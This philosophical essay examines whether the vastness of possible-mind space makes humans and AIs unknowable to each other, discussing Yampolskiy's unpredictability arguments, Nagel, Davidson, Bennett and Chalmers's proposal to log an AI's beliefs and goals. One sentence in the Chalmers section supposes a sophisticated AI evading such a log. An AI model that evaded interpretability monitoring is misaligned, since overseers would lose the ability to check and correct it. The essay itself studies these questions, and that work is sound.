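# Does an infinity of possible minds make minds unknowable to one another?

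## The argument from infinitely many minds

The space of possible minds, or mind design space, is the set of all minds that could exist, whether or not any of them ever does. It includes the minds of humans, other animals, any intelligent life elsewhere, and machines that nobody has built yet. Philosophers and computer scientists have used the idea mostly to counter the habit of treating human psychology as the template for intelligence in general. Many writers also describe the space as vast or infinite, from which it seems to follow that an artificial intelligence (AI) might be almost anything, and that people and the AI therefore have no prospect of knowing each other. This is mutual unknowability, the claim that neither of two minds can know the other. It goes further than the familiar worry that people may fail to understand their machines, because it applies in both directions.

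### Sloman's space and Yudkowsky's map

The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from a 1984 essay by the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in that space the minds that arose on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, forms that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI people might build. Sloman cared more about how the space is organised than about how big it is. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, recounts that Sloman rejected both a two-way division into things with minds and things without, and a smooth continuum between them. He saw many discontinuities in the space, and he wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain those abilities by the kinds of virtual machine that would produce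 them. (A virtual machine exists as running software. The pawns and threats inside a chess program are parts of one, and no one would find them by opening the computer's case.) He distinguished minds by, among other things, whether they work serially or in parallel, whether they can be reprogrammed, and whether they can model other minds.

Sloman's view of intelligibility was nearly the opposite of the argument that now uses his phrase. In *Can we design a mind?* (2002), the slides of a keynote lecture, he proposed that the space of designs has "an intelligible structure", that this structure limited what evolution could produce, and that someone who learns the trade-offs within it can begin to understand particular minds, including artificial ones. He was disagreeing with people who regard evolved minds as inherently unintelligible, a tangle of mechanisms that happen to keep the genes going.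 He meant the kind of understanding a designer has. To understand a clock, for example, is to know what supplies its energy, how the energy reaches the hands and what regulates the flow. His proposal was more a research programme than a result, since he conceded in the same lecture that researchers did not know what capabilities humans actually have.

The best-known picture of the space of possible minds is a map that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, described in 2008. A tiny circle in one corner holds all humans, and a slightly larger one around it holds all biological life. The rest of the huge map is minds-in-general. The map lies within a still larger space of optimisation processes. Natural selection belongs in that larger space but outside the map, because it produces intricate machinery without being a mind.

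Yudkowsky also put a number on the possible minds, counting only those whose makeup fits into a trillion bits or less, where a bit is a single yes-or-no choice. A trillion bits allow two to the trillionth power different settings, a number that would take some 300 billion digits to write out. Every claim that all minds do X therefore has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and every claim that at least one mind does X has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concluded that we should be slow to say that all minds do something, or that none does. He was criticising people who imagine themselves in an AI's place, notice what they would do there, and announce that any AI would do the same. He recommended reasoning instead from the makeup of a particular mind to its behaviour, by ordinary cause and effect. That advice makes sense only if such reasoning can succeed for at least some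 minds, so he did not intend the count as a premise for unknowability. The count is also finite, so it does not involve an infinity of minds.

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work, repeats this reasoning with a billion binary design choices, which give at least 2^1,000,000,000 designs. The entry adds that one may still ask what *most* designs have in common, a qualification that is easy to miss in the original. "Chances to be false" in these counts means opportunities for a counterexample, and some universal claims remain true however many opportunities there are. For example, every program that runs on a finite computer has finite memory.

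### Minds as numbers

Yampolskiy's 2014 paper gives the picture a mathematical form using two ideas from computer science, programs and Turing machines. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is the standard idealisation of such a machine. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed, finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape.

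The first premise is materialism. Yampolskiy reasons that if minds are physical, then accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible, and those simulations belong to the same class as the programs that engineers write. He therefore equates the space of minds with the space of programs that would exhibit intelligence if properly embodied, whether in a robot or in a simulated world. Every program is a string of zeros and ones, and every such string represents a whole number, so each mind has its own number. Someone who thinks that minds require living tissue will reject equating minds with programs. That objection matters less for the narrower question of AI, because everyone agrees that AI systems are programs.

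To show that there are infinitely many minds, he assumes that one differing piece of knowledge is enough to make two minds distinct, as it seems to be with identical twins. Suppose a mind M has the favourite number N. A copy of M whose favourite number is N + 1 is then a new mind. Copying can continue in this way forever, adding 1 each time and never repeating a mind, so the set of minds is infinite. The set is also countable, which means that its members can be listed one after another, like the whole numbers. This follows from the numbering, since any infinite set of whole numbers is countable.

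A second proof varies the design of minds rather than their knowledge. One mind pauses for one nanosecond after every step of computation, the next for two nanoseconds, the next for three, and so on without end. All these minds can solve the same problems, though some are extremely slow. Yampolskiy notes that adding ever more sensors or limbs would give a similar proof for bodies.

These proofs are sound given their assumptions, but they rely on trivial differences between minds. Someone who knew M thoroughly would know everything about each of its descendants except a single number, and someone who knew the quick mind would only have to measure the speed of the slow ones to know them too. An infinite list of minds may therefore contain very little variety. The infinity proofs give no reason to think the space of minds is varied, though Yampolskiy has other grounds for thinking so, chiefly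 a long survey of taxonomies that other people have proposed.

Yampolskiy draws further consequences from countability. If minds are ordered by their numbers, there is a smallest mind and no largest, though he adds that once minds are embodied, the physical limits on computation may set a largest one. One could generate every mind in turn by taking each whole number, checking whether it encodes a mind, and keeping or discarding it. The check is hard because Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general method for deciding from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, and being intelligent is presumably such a property. He gets around this by imposing an arbitrary time limit on the check, which may then misjudge slow cases.

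The argument depends on the size of minds. There are only 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 binary strings of length *n* or less, counting the empty one, so an infinite set of minds must include strings longer than any given *n*. Yampolskiy concludes that for any mind, some other mind has far more states, where a state is a complete configuration of the mind at one moment. He then appeals to the pigeonhole principle, that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. If a mind with 1,000 possible states tries to mirror a mind with 1,001 by assigning one of its own states to each of the other's, at least two of the other mind's states will look the same to it. Since a human mind has finitely many states, there are minds that, he writes, "can never be fully understood by a human mind". Whether understanding requires such a state-by-state copy is open to dispute. Yampolskiy restated his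 account of the space in 2015 and again in *Taxonomies of Intelligence* (2023).

### The argument in seven steps

With these materials the argument for mutual unknowability runs as follows.

1. Minds are infinite in number.
2. For any mind, there are others with many more states.
3. A mind cannot fully understand a mind that has more states than it has itself.
4. So every mind has some mind that it cannot fully understand.
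5. An AI is in effect an arbitrary member of mind design space.
6. So any given AI is unknowable to us.
7. And we are unknowable to it.

Yampolskiy's 2014 paper asserts the first four steps. The last three do not appear in it, and they are the steps under examination.

Let U(x, y) mean "x can fully understand y". Step 4 is then the claim that for every x there is some y such that U(x, y) is false. This could be true even if people can fully understand every AI that anyone ever builds, as long as nobody builds the minds they can't fully understand. Step 6 is about a particular AI, and the only link between "some mind" and "this one" is the premise that an AI is an arbitrary member of the space of possible minds. Step 4 also rules out only *full* understanding, while step 6 rules out any knowledge. People can know a good deal about something without fully understanding it, just as meteorologists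 know a good deal about tomorrow's weather without fully understanding the atmosphere.

The claim that we are unknowable to the AI needs separate support. If an AI has more states than a human being, the pigeonhole reasoning only limits the human's knowledge of the AI, so the difference in size can't support this claim. Presumably the claim rests instead on arbitrariness, because to a mind picked from anywhere in the space of possible minds, humanity is just another tiny region in no special place.

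### What "arbitrary" requires

Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given program, and infinitely many are longer. Picking a mind at random requires a probability measure, a rule that assigns each set of possible minds a share of the total probability, so that the shares of non-overlapping sets add up and the whole space gets exactly 1. An infinite list does not come with such a rule, so we cannot conclude from program lengths alone that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be larger than a human one. *Artificial Fun* (2016), a paper that builds on Yampolskiy's work, argues that because human minds can perform only a limited number of algorithms, the majority of possible minds are more intelligent than human minds. This claim also requires a measure, because "most" and "majority" are undefined for infinitely many minds until someone specifies how to weigh them.

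Yampolskiy gave the first four steps but left the substance of the fifth as a research question. His 2014 paper ends by proposing a new field, "intellectology", whose future topics include the probability distribution of minds over the space, the attractors within it (regions toward which different processes of design or evolution tend to lead), and the effect of design choices on how densely minds fill each part. However, he also predicts that the field will bring out the inhumanity of "most possible minds", which seems to depend on a measure he has not given.

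Arbital comes closest to asserting that an AI is an arbitrary member of the space when it remarks that "Artificial Intelligence" just refers to everything outside the human dot. That remark describes how broad the term is. "Vertebrate" is also a broad term, but that doesn't make a household pet a random vertebrate. Readers of Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt early on. In a discussion thread, *Seq Rerun: The Design Space of Minds in General*, a commenter signing as Maelin distinguished the AIs that humans could invent in the near term from all possible AIs, because some designs are almost certainly too complex or too alien for anyone to build soon. Maelin could not say how far the near-term group overlaps with evolved minds.

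Most current AIs are neural networks, and training picks them out from the many possible ones. A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. A computer sets the weights by gradient descent, rather than engineers setting them by hand. Engineers choose a measure of error, and the computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, so that the new weight equals the old weight minus a step size times the slope of the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. A large language model is a very large neural network trained this way to predict the next piece of text, mostly in human writing. Developers usually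 follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out responses or actions, receives a numerical reward, and has its weights changed to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

Much of the feeling that AI systems must be inscrutable comes from this training procedure. Sloman's clockmaker knows the clock because he designed it, but nobody designed the weights of an AI system. But training has a fixed target and a fixed body of data, so on its face it does not look like a random draw from the set of all programs. Whether it still amounts to an arbitrary draw is an empirical question.

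### From strange to unknowable

Popular writing sometimes concludes that possible minds are hard to know simply because the space of them is so large. *The Astonishing Vastness of Mind Space* (2023), an article in the online magazine Mindplex, represents human intelligence as a sum of abilities, I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ. It represents a superintelligence as the same abilities, each multiplied by some factor, plus a term X for an "alien extra". The article says that possible minds vary in unfathomable ways and that people cannot foresee what X will bring. But X is one term in a sum whose other terms are familiar. The article also rejects fatalism and urges people to change the conditions under which developers build AI, to reduce the risk of a dangerous X. This advice assumes that people can know something about how those conditions affect the outcome.

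Yampolskiy (2019) makes a more careful case for a conclusion like step 6 in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, citing his earlier pigeonhole passage in support. He claims that for certain decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. An explanation has to be simpler than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision, so explaining is a kind of lossless compression, and no compression method can shorten every string. His example is a network that judges mortgage applications on a hundred features. A full report of the features and weights would help no one, while an explanation that names the top two leaves out the other 98, which also contributed. He also claims that some fully accurate explanations would be beyond any human being, because of a gap in intelligence like the one between an adult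 and a five-year-old who asks where babies come from.

Neither claim depends on an AI being an arbitrary draw. Both rest on complexity and ability, so they are narrower than step 6. Yampolskiy limits them to certain decisions, requires 100 per cent accuracy, and says that simple AIs in restricted domains, such as noughts and crosses, are explainable and comprehensible. An account of the mortgage network that predicted nearly all of its decisions would not meet his standard, but many people would still call it knowledge of the network.

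*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the study of the inner workings of neural networks, presents a view directly opposed to step 6. A machine may use many concepts that humans don't have, but in the paper's sense a concept is *alien* only if it plays a causal part in the machine's computation and is fundamentally incomprehensible to humans. The "no alien concepts" conjecture is that there are no such concepts, at least among those that matter to the machine's behaviour. A related thesis, strong explanatory optimism, holds that people could understand generally intelligent systems given enough time, good explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. Both are conjectures, and "enough time" might be longer than anyone has.

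*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on large language models as alien minds, discusses the AI researcher Jakub Pachocki's description of advanced AI as an "alien mind" that arises from a process fundamentally different from biological cognition. It raises the possibility that another intelligence organises its knowledge by distinctions unavailable to humans. It also allows for a milder strangeness, in which an AI has ideas that people were unlikely to reach but can follow once someone presents them. An AI with many such ideas would be surprising to work with, but people could still come to know it.

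## What it means to know another mind

People can know a mind in several ways, and a proof that one of them is impossible may not rule out the others. For example, a woman walking her dog may be able to say that it will turn left at the next corner, which is predicting acts. Or she may not know which way it will turn but be sure that it will end up outside the butcher's, which is predicting outcomes. A neuroscientist could give a mechanistic explanation of the walk by tracing how a smell excites cells in the dog's nose and brain and makes its legs move. The owner explains the same walk by saying that the dog wants a bone and believes the butcher has one. This is interpretation, which means making sense of a mind by attributing beliefs, desires and meanings to it. Neither the owner nor the neuroscientist knows how the street smells to the dog. Knowing that would be part of knowing what it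 is like to be the dog.

People often have some of these five kinds of knowledge about a mind without having the others. The owner interprets her dog well without knowing any neuroscience, and the neuroscientist may understand every cell but be unable to calculate fast enough to predict where the dog will go next. Each kind of knowledge can also be full or partial. Some knowledge is possible in principle but not in practice. With a chess program's code and enough paper, a person could work out its next move by hand, but this might take longer than a lifetime.

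Nobody can observe a mind that does not exist yet, so people have to reason from what they know about how it will be made. Once it exists, they can question and test it, and if it is a computer program, they can also examine its internal workings. Knowledge between two minds may also be one-sided. Parents predict a toddler's tantrums far better than the toddler predicts what they will do.

### Unforeseen moves, foreseen wins

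In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what he is claiming when he calls Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, a better player than some ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He would guess the next move of either by picking whatever looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. But his belief is still testable, because he expects their game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov, and many other positions would prove him wrong.

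His second example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, yet he confidently predicts the arrival, and he could do so without knowing where in the city the drive begins. His way of predicting works only for the destination. By contrast, if a coin starts at heads and turns over once a minute, the same rule gives its face after thirty-seven minutes or a hundred. To predict the arrival, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. Knowing what his friend wants takes interpretation, and the forecast depends on it. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the friend's planning skill and knowledge of the city would make the forecast less reliable.

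The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, were in the passenger's position. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that when they made it play better than any human, they necessarily lost the ability to foresee its exact moves. If they could have found those moves themselves, they could have beaten Kasparov without it. But they knew that it would try to win. The entry, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, describes an odd state of mind in which we become less sure of a clever agent's exact actions and more sure of their final result. Top players no longer play against machines because "you know the outcome," Kasparov says in *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler.

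In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) extends the lesson of Deep Blue, arguing that it is impossible to predict precisely and consistently which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its goals, even if we know what those goals are. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

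The proof is fairly convincing when applied to a person who has to foresee every decision by unaided thought. But someone who runs a copy of the system on a second computer can read off its decisions without being clever. The person and the second computer may together be as smart as the superintelligence, but the person still has the prediction. The proof also leaves room for predicting most decisions, or the easy ones. A beginner who sees a pawn attack a grandmaster's queen can guess that the queen is about to move. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and claims only that their accuracy is limited.

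He suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing an action. He adds that, as a rule of thumb, surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. The rule can only be rough. He quotes Arbital's warning that an AI less competent than a human might still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people have difficulty handling.

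How well we can know another mind also depends on the domain. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our own minds. The best chess programs are uncontainable for a novice within the game, but in the wider world the novice knows quite well what they can do, and knows, for example, that they won't knock over the pieces.

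Vinge made a much broader claim about minds that do not exist yet. In a 1993 paper that Yampolskiy quotes, he described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", where even their most diligent extrapolations ended in the unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagreed. He thought it reasonably safe to predict that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several such agents competed, economic theory should predict some of their behaviour. And since people would create the first superintelligence, their values would probably narrow the long-run future to a fairly small number of possibilities. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting with the laws of physics and working out which futures they exclude.

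Nobody has been able to check these forecasts. But Bostrom's are mainly about outcomes, so they could all be right even if no one could foresee any step a superintelligence would take. Yampolskiy grants that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without predicting its intermediate steps, just as they predict physical processes without tracking individual atoms.

He still has a good reason to care about the steps. He argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. A passenger who is sure of reaching the airport may still want to know whether the driver stops for pedestrians. In many real cases, people also know the goal only in vague terms, such as "make the world better", so any forecast of the outcome is vague too.

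None of this makes us unpredictable to the machine. Theorems about two predictors set limits that apply whichever one is smarter, but when unpredictability comes from superior intelligence, only the smarter mind is hard to predict. If anything, a mind much smarter than ours should find us easier to predict.

### Resembling a mind and knowing it

Yampolskiy's 2014 paper also defines understanding in a way that would make mutual unknowability almost automatic. He proposes that two minds understand each other "if given the same set of inputs they produce ...". In his example, each mind sees the start of a sequence of numbers and predicts the rest, and the two understand each other if their predictions agree. He gives this definition while discussing communication, where he points out that minds may struggle to understand each other if they share no protocol, culture or environment.

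But being like a mind is different from knowing it. A schoolchild who works out 17 × 23 on paper can predict that a calculator will display 391 without being like a calculator herself. Two calculators of the same model give the same output for every input, yet neither understands anything about the other. The definition also fails for people. A therapist who has no fear of spiders may know exactly how a patient will react to one. Their outputs for that input differ, and the difference is part of what she knows about him.

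On a strict reading, no two people understand each other, since any two will answer some question differently, such as "What is your name?" Even the copies in Yampolskiy's infinity proof, which differ only in their favourite number, would not understand each other. The word "similar" allows a looser reading, but then the result depends on how similar the outputs must be. If agreement on most ordinary questions were enough, a person and a language model trained on human writing might count as understanding each other.

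Agreement is still some evidence of understanding. If two strangers both continue 2, 4, 6 with 8, they are probably following the same rule, which gives them a starting point for understanding each other. Yampolskiy offers a second definition, under which a mind understands another mind's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. This definition gives the right result for the schoolchild and the therapist, but it covers only the prediction of acts. A neighbour who knows that you leave the house at eight every morning may have no idea why.

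### The bat and the lion

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel used bats to show how much a person could know about an animal without knowing what it is like to be one. He argued that an organism has conscious experience only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism. Most bats find their way by sonar, making high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes from objects around them. Humans have no sense that works this way. Nagel could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but that would tell him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for a bat to be a bat.

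Biologists can explain how a bat's brain compares a shriek with its echo. Anyone watching can interpret the bat as hunting a moth and predict, with fair success, that it will catch one. Nagel's argument concerns only what it is like to be the bat. He thought we could know even this in part, by ascribing general types of experience to bats, such as pain, fear and hunger.

Nagel's argument also works in both directions. He imagined intelligent bats or Martians who tried to conceive of what it is like to be human and found that their minds were not built for it. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing it is like to be us. This is a kind of mutual unknowability, but it doesn't depend on the number of possible minds. It arises even between humans and bats, which are both mammals, and Nagel found the same barrier between people when one of them has been deaf and blind from birth.

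Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him" concerns interpretation. He gave no argument for it, but the lines just before it are about people. Wittgenstein observes that one human being can be a complete enigma to another, and that a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions may master the language and still not understand the inhabitants. Read with those lines, the remark suggests that a dictionary of lion speech would not help us much, because we would not share the lion's way of life and would miss the point of what it said.

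It's hard to know how far to take this. Lions eat, sleep, quarrel and guard their cubs, so we could understand a lion easily enough if it said it was hungry. If we could understand nothing it said, it would be fair to ask why we called its noises talk.

### Davidson against the untranslatable mind

The American philosopher Donald Davidson built an argument around that question in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). He attacked the idea that other cultures or species might divide up the world with concepts so unlike ours that nobody could translate between them. We can set out his argument as follows.

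1. A conceptual scheme goes with a language, and two schemes differ only if no one can translate the language of one into the language of the other.
2. A scheme has to fit the world or the evidence, and to say that it fits comes to no more than saying that it is largely true. So a totally alien scheme would be a language whose sentences are mostly true but which we could never translate.
3. We have no grip on what it is for the sentences of a language to be true that is independent of translation.
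4. So the idea of a largely true but untranslatable language makes no sense to us. Whatever we took as evidence that some activity was beyond all interpretation would also be evidence that it was not speech.
5. To find out what speakers mean, we have to assume that they and we agree about most things. So we can recognise disagreement only against a background of agreement.

The third premise relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's account of truth. A theory of truth for German, written in English, should yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence. Davidson argued that if we can't supply that translation, we don't know what we mean when we call the sentence true.

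The fifth premise concerns partial failures of translation. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted sailing boats, which differ in where the smaller mast stands.) He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. To work out what he means, you need some idea of what he believes, and vice versa. You start by assuming that he sees roughly what you see, then revise your interpretation of his words or beliefs until he makes sense. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. This process could never show that his whole way of thinking was foreign to yours.

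If Davidson is right, nobody could have good reason to say "this machine has beliefs, and no one could ever know any of them", because any evidence that it has beliefs would already support some interpretation of them. His conclusion also applies in both directions, since a translation can be reversed. But it concerns only partial interpretation. Someone might know many of an AI's beliefs and still have no idea how the system works or what it will do next.

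Critics have objected most to the inference that if we could never recognise a mind as a mind, it isn't there, which doesn't obviously follow. The argument is also about speakers. Davidson argued elsewhere that a creature can't have beliefs unless it can interpret the speech of another. This would mean that bats and dogs have no beliefs, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He saw the argument as a form of idealism, because it limits what can exist to what humans can think about. He asked us to imagine beings with a permanent mental age of nine, who can never understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism or Gödel's theorem. One of them might suspect that some truths are forever beyond creatures like himself, and he would be right. Another, reasoning as Davidson does, would tell him that the suspicion made no sense.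 There could be beings who understand things we never can, just as we understand things the nine-year-olds never can, so Davidson's reasoning is no more reliable when we use it. Nagel held that we can have the general idea of things we are unable to conceive without being able to say what any of them are.

I think Nagel is right about full understanding, but his example is consistent with much of Davidson's conclusion. Nine-year-olds understand a great deal about adults. They know when an adult is hungry, angry or looking for the car keys, even if they can't follow what she does at work. The two philosophers can therefore agree that we could partly interpret a superior mind. Neither argument settles whether the part we could interpret would include the things we most need to know. Nagel argued only that some unfamiliar minds could be beyond our understanding.

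### Bennett on drives and experience

In *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2021), Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, gives a more detailed account of how interpretation might fail. He starts from the puzzle of why we see no sign of extraterrestrial life when it ought to be common. He supposes that a nearby alien intelligence is sending out radio signals, without trying to reach us or hide, and asks why we might miss them.

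His answer builds on a theory of intent from Bennett (2021), in *Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task*. An organism's surroundings, its senses, its means of action and its compulsions, such as hunger and pain, together set it a task, and its way of thinking is a solution to that task. To work out what someone else is up to, it assumes that the other sees the world much as it does, and looks for a goal that would explain the behaviour. Communication is then possible only between agents with approximately the same solution. A mind with a different task might attach other meanings to a signal, or find meaning where we notice nothing. Its behaviour could look insane or mindless to us. (Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected aliens to be intelligible because they would face the same basic constraints as we do.)

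Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, states the theory formally. Each organism *o* has a finite vocabulary, *vₒ*, made up of the true-or-false statements about the world that its body, brain and local environment allow it to represent. It also has a preference function, *nₒ*, which assigns a number to each possible goal and arises from the organism's feelings. When another organism *k* does something that affects *o*, there is a set Γ of goals that would account for what *k* did. Organism *o* narrows the set down in two stages:

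- *K* = the goals α in Γ for which *nₒ*(α) is highest;
- the inferred intent of *k* = the weakest goal in *K*, meaning the most general one, which allows the most ways of acting.

The preference function in the first stage belongs to *o*, the observer. Suppose a guest starts moving the jars in your kitchen. He could be making dinner, or he could be arranging the jars by how much light they reflect. You conclude that he is making dinner, because that is what you would be doing in his place. This usually works with human guests, but you would be wrong about a guest who cared about reflected light.

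Bennett derives five conditions for comprehending what another organism means. The two organisms must be able to affect each other, and they must have similar feelings, experiences and preferences. Both must also be "reasonably performant", by which he means about as rational as natural selection tends to make an organism. Similarity is mutual, so if Bennett's conditions are correct, a very alien machine and a human would each fail to comprehend the other. Of the arguments here, this one comes closest to supporting mutual unknowability in the sense that matters for interpretation.

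Much depends, though, on the rule that observers substitute their own preferences for the other's. People also interpret minds in other ways. In the 1940s the zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out that a honeybee's dance shows other bees the direction and distance of food. He did so by comparing the dances with where the bees then went, without sharing their craving for nectar. An observer can estimate *k*'s preferences from *k*'s behaviour in much the same way, and correct the estimate after seeing more behaviour. Bennett concedes that one could use correlation to decode a signal and learn something of its possible meanings, even if they were incomprehensible. He would presumably say that von Frisch decoded the dance without comprehending it, so the dispute is partly about what "comprehend" means.

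His formalism also allows a more serious obstacle, in which the vocabulary *vₒ* contains nothing like the contents of *k*'s vocabulary. Then *o* can't represent *k*'s goal at all, however carefully it observes. This resembles Nagel's point about the nine-year-olds. But people have found ways to extend their vocabulary. We can't hear most bat calls, but biologists record them and study them on a screen.

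Bennett's argument from compression seems weaker to me. The more efficiently a message is compressed, the more it looks like random noise to anyone without the decoder. Bennett argues that a superintelligence would form highly compressed representations of the world, because these predict better, and so its reasons might be as unreadable to us as a compressed signal. But the engineers who study an AI have the system that does the encoding and decoding, as well as its signals. Compression also often makes an idea easier to grasp. In Bennett's own example, only one straight line passes through two points, while infinitely many more complicated curves do, and the straight line is the easiest of these to understand.

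Bennett, like Davidson, links our ability to recognise a mind to its similarity to ours. If what happened to us came from preferences entirely unlike ours, he writes, we might fail to realise that there was an organism behind it. Davidson thought the idea of such a hidden mind made no clear sense, but Bennett treats it as a danger. He doesn't think language models are minds of this sort. He argues that they have no feelings to drive them, so they "do not mean anything at all" by what they write, and that people who find intentions in their words are repeating the mistake of users who attributed feelings to ELIZA, an early chatbot. The danger would come from a future machine with feelings that resembled ours but were slightly out of balance. He proposes giving machines human-like feelings and experiences, so on his account the builders have some control over whether an AI is knowable.

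### Attributing beliefs and goals to an AI

An interpreter who can look inside a system may not need to share its drives. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes what it would take to interpret an AI from its internal workings. He focuses on propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring that it is hot outside. To identify these, an interpreter needs to know more than which concepts are active. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The interpreter also needs to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that believes lenders often refuse loans to some group is very different from one that has this as its goal.

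Chalmers starts from radical interpretation, a philosophical exercise of the 1970s. Davidson's interpreter tried to work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from the stranger's behaviour. The philosopher David Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the facts about his brain, and asked how to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from those. Nobody knows that much about a real person, but researchers can come close with an AI. They can record its structure, weights, internal activity, inputs and outputs, and test what it would do in other conditions. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would turn these facts into a running list of the AI's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the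 goal of making that move.

Two principles would help to fill in such a log. The first is that an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a unit that becomes active mainly when the system sees cats probably represents cats. The second concerns how the system uses the state. If boosting the unit's activity makes the system talk about cats or look for them, that is further evidence that the unit represents cats. An interpreter can apply both principles without sharing the system's desires, and researchers have begun to use methods of both kinds on language models, though still in limited ways.

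Chalmers grants that AI psychology may turn out to be very different from ours. But he expects AI systems to follow at least some version of the principle that an agent who desires something will act in ways it believes will bring it about, because this is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire. His argument resembles Davidson's but assumes less, since it doesn't require the system to speak or to agree with us about most things. Chalmers also allows for "generalised" attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Some of an AI's propositions might be ones that no human language can express, and for these he suggests inventing new notation to capture them as well as possible, if imperfectly.

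A *full* log is impossible, even for a human mind. Anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so even a simple believer may have infinitely many beliefs. With other people, we manage by knowing only the beliefs that matter at the time, and Chalmers would have the log list only the active or most significant ones. Other limits are more troublesome. No one has a complete theory of what makes an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another, and the answer may depend on the system's surroundings as well as its internal workings. A sophisticated AI might also find ways to evade the log.

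Chalmers does not expect interpretation to replace the other kinds of knowledge. An account of an AI's algorithm will often predict its actions better than a list of beliefs and goals, but it may be too complicated for people to follow, and it won't give the system's reasons. Consciousness is even harder to know about. He thinks we may need a scientific theory of how physical or computational states give rise to experience before we can tell from a computation what it is like to be the system, if it is like anything. Without that theory, researchers could have an accurate log of an AI's goals and judgements and still not know whether it felt anything.

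## What infinity does and does not imply

### From some minds to any mind

The first four steps of the argument for mutual unknowability lead to the claim that for every mind, there is some mind it cannot fully understand. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that any given mind is unknowable. The mistake is easier to see with whole numbers, which are also infinite. Someone who reads out two digits a second, day and night, will get through fewer than six billion digits in ninety years, so for every human reader there are numbers too long to read. But that doesn't make 7 unknowable. And for every number, however long, there could be a reader who lives long enough to finish it, so no number is unknowable in itself.

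People can also know things about every member of an infinite set. Every whole number is odd or even, and anyone can tell which from its last digit, even if the number would take a thousand years to read.

Belonging to an infinite set also does not make a program hard to know. There are infinitely many programs for playing noughts and crosses, since a programmer can add a pause of any length before each move. Yet Yampolskiy (2020) grants in *On Controllability of AI* that people can verify a fixed program of this kind from its source code. One may doubt that such a program has a mind, but then something other than infinity must make real minds unknowable.

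The favourite-number proof shows how little step 4 might imply. Some copy of the mind M has a favourite number with more digits than any human could read, so nobody could fully know that copy. But someone who knew M would know everything about the copy except those digits.

### Counting states

Step 3 relies on Yampolskiy's pigeonhole argument that a mind cannot mirror a mind that has more states. But people can understand some things without mirroring them state by state.

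A row of 300 switches could count in binary, adding one at every tick and returning to zero once every switch is on. It would have 2³⁰⁰ states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet the first sentence of this paragraph fully describes how it works, and a patient person could use that description to work out on paper which switches will be on after a million ticks, or after 10⁸⁰.

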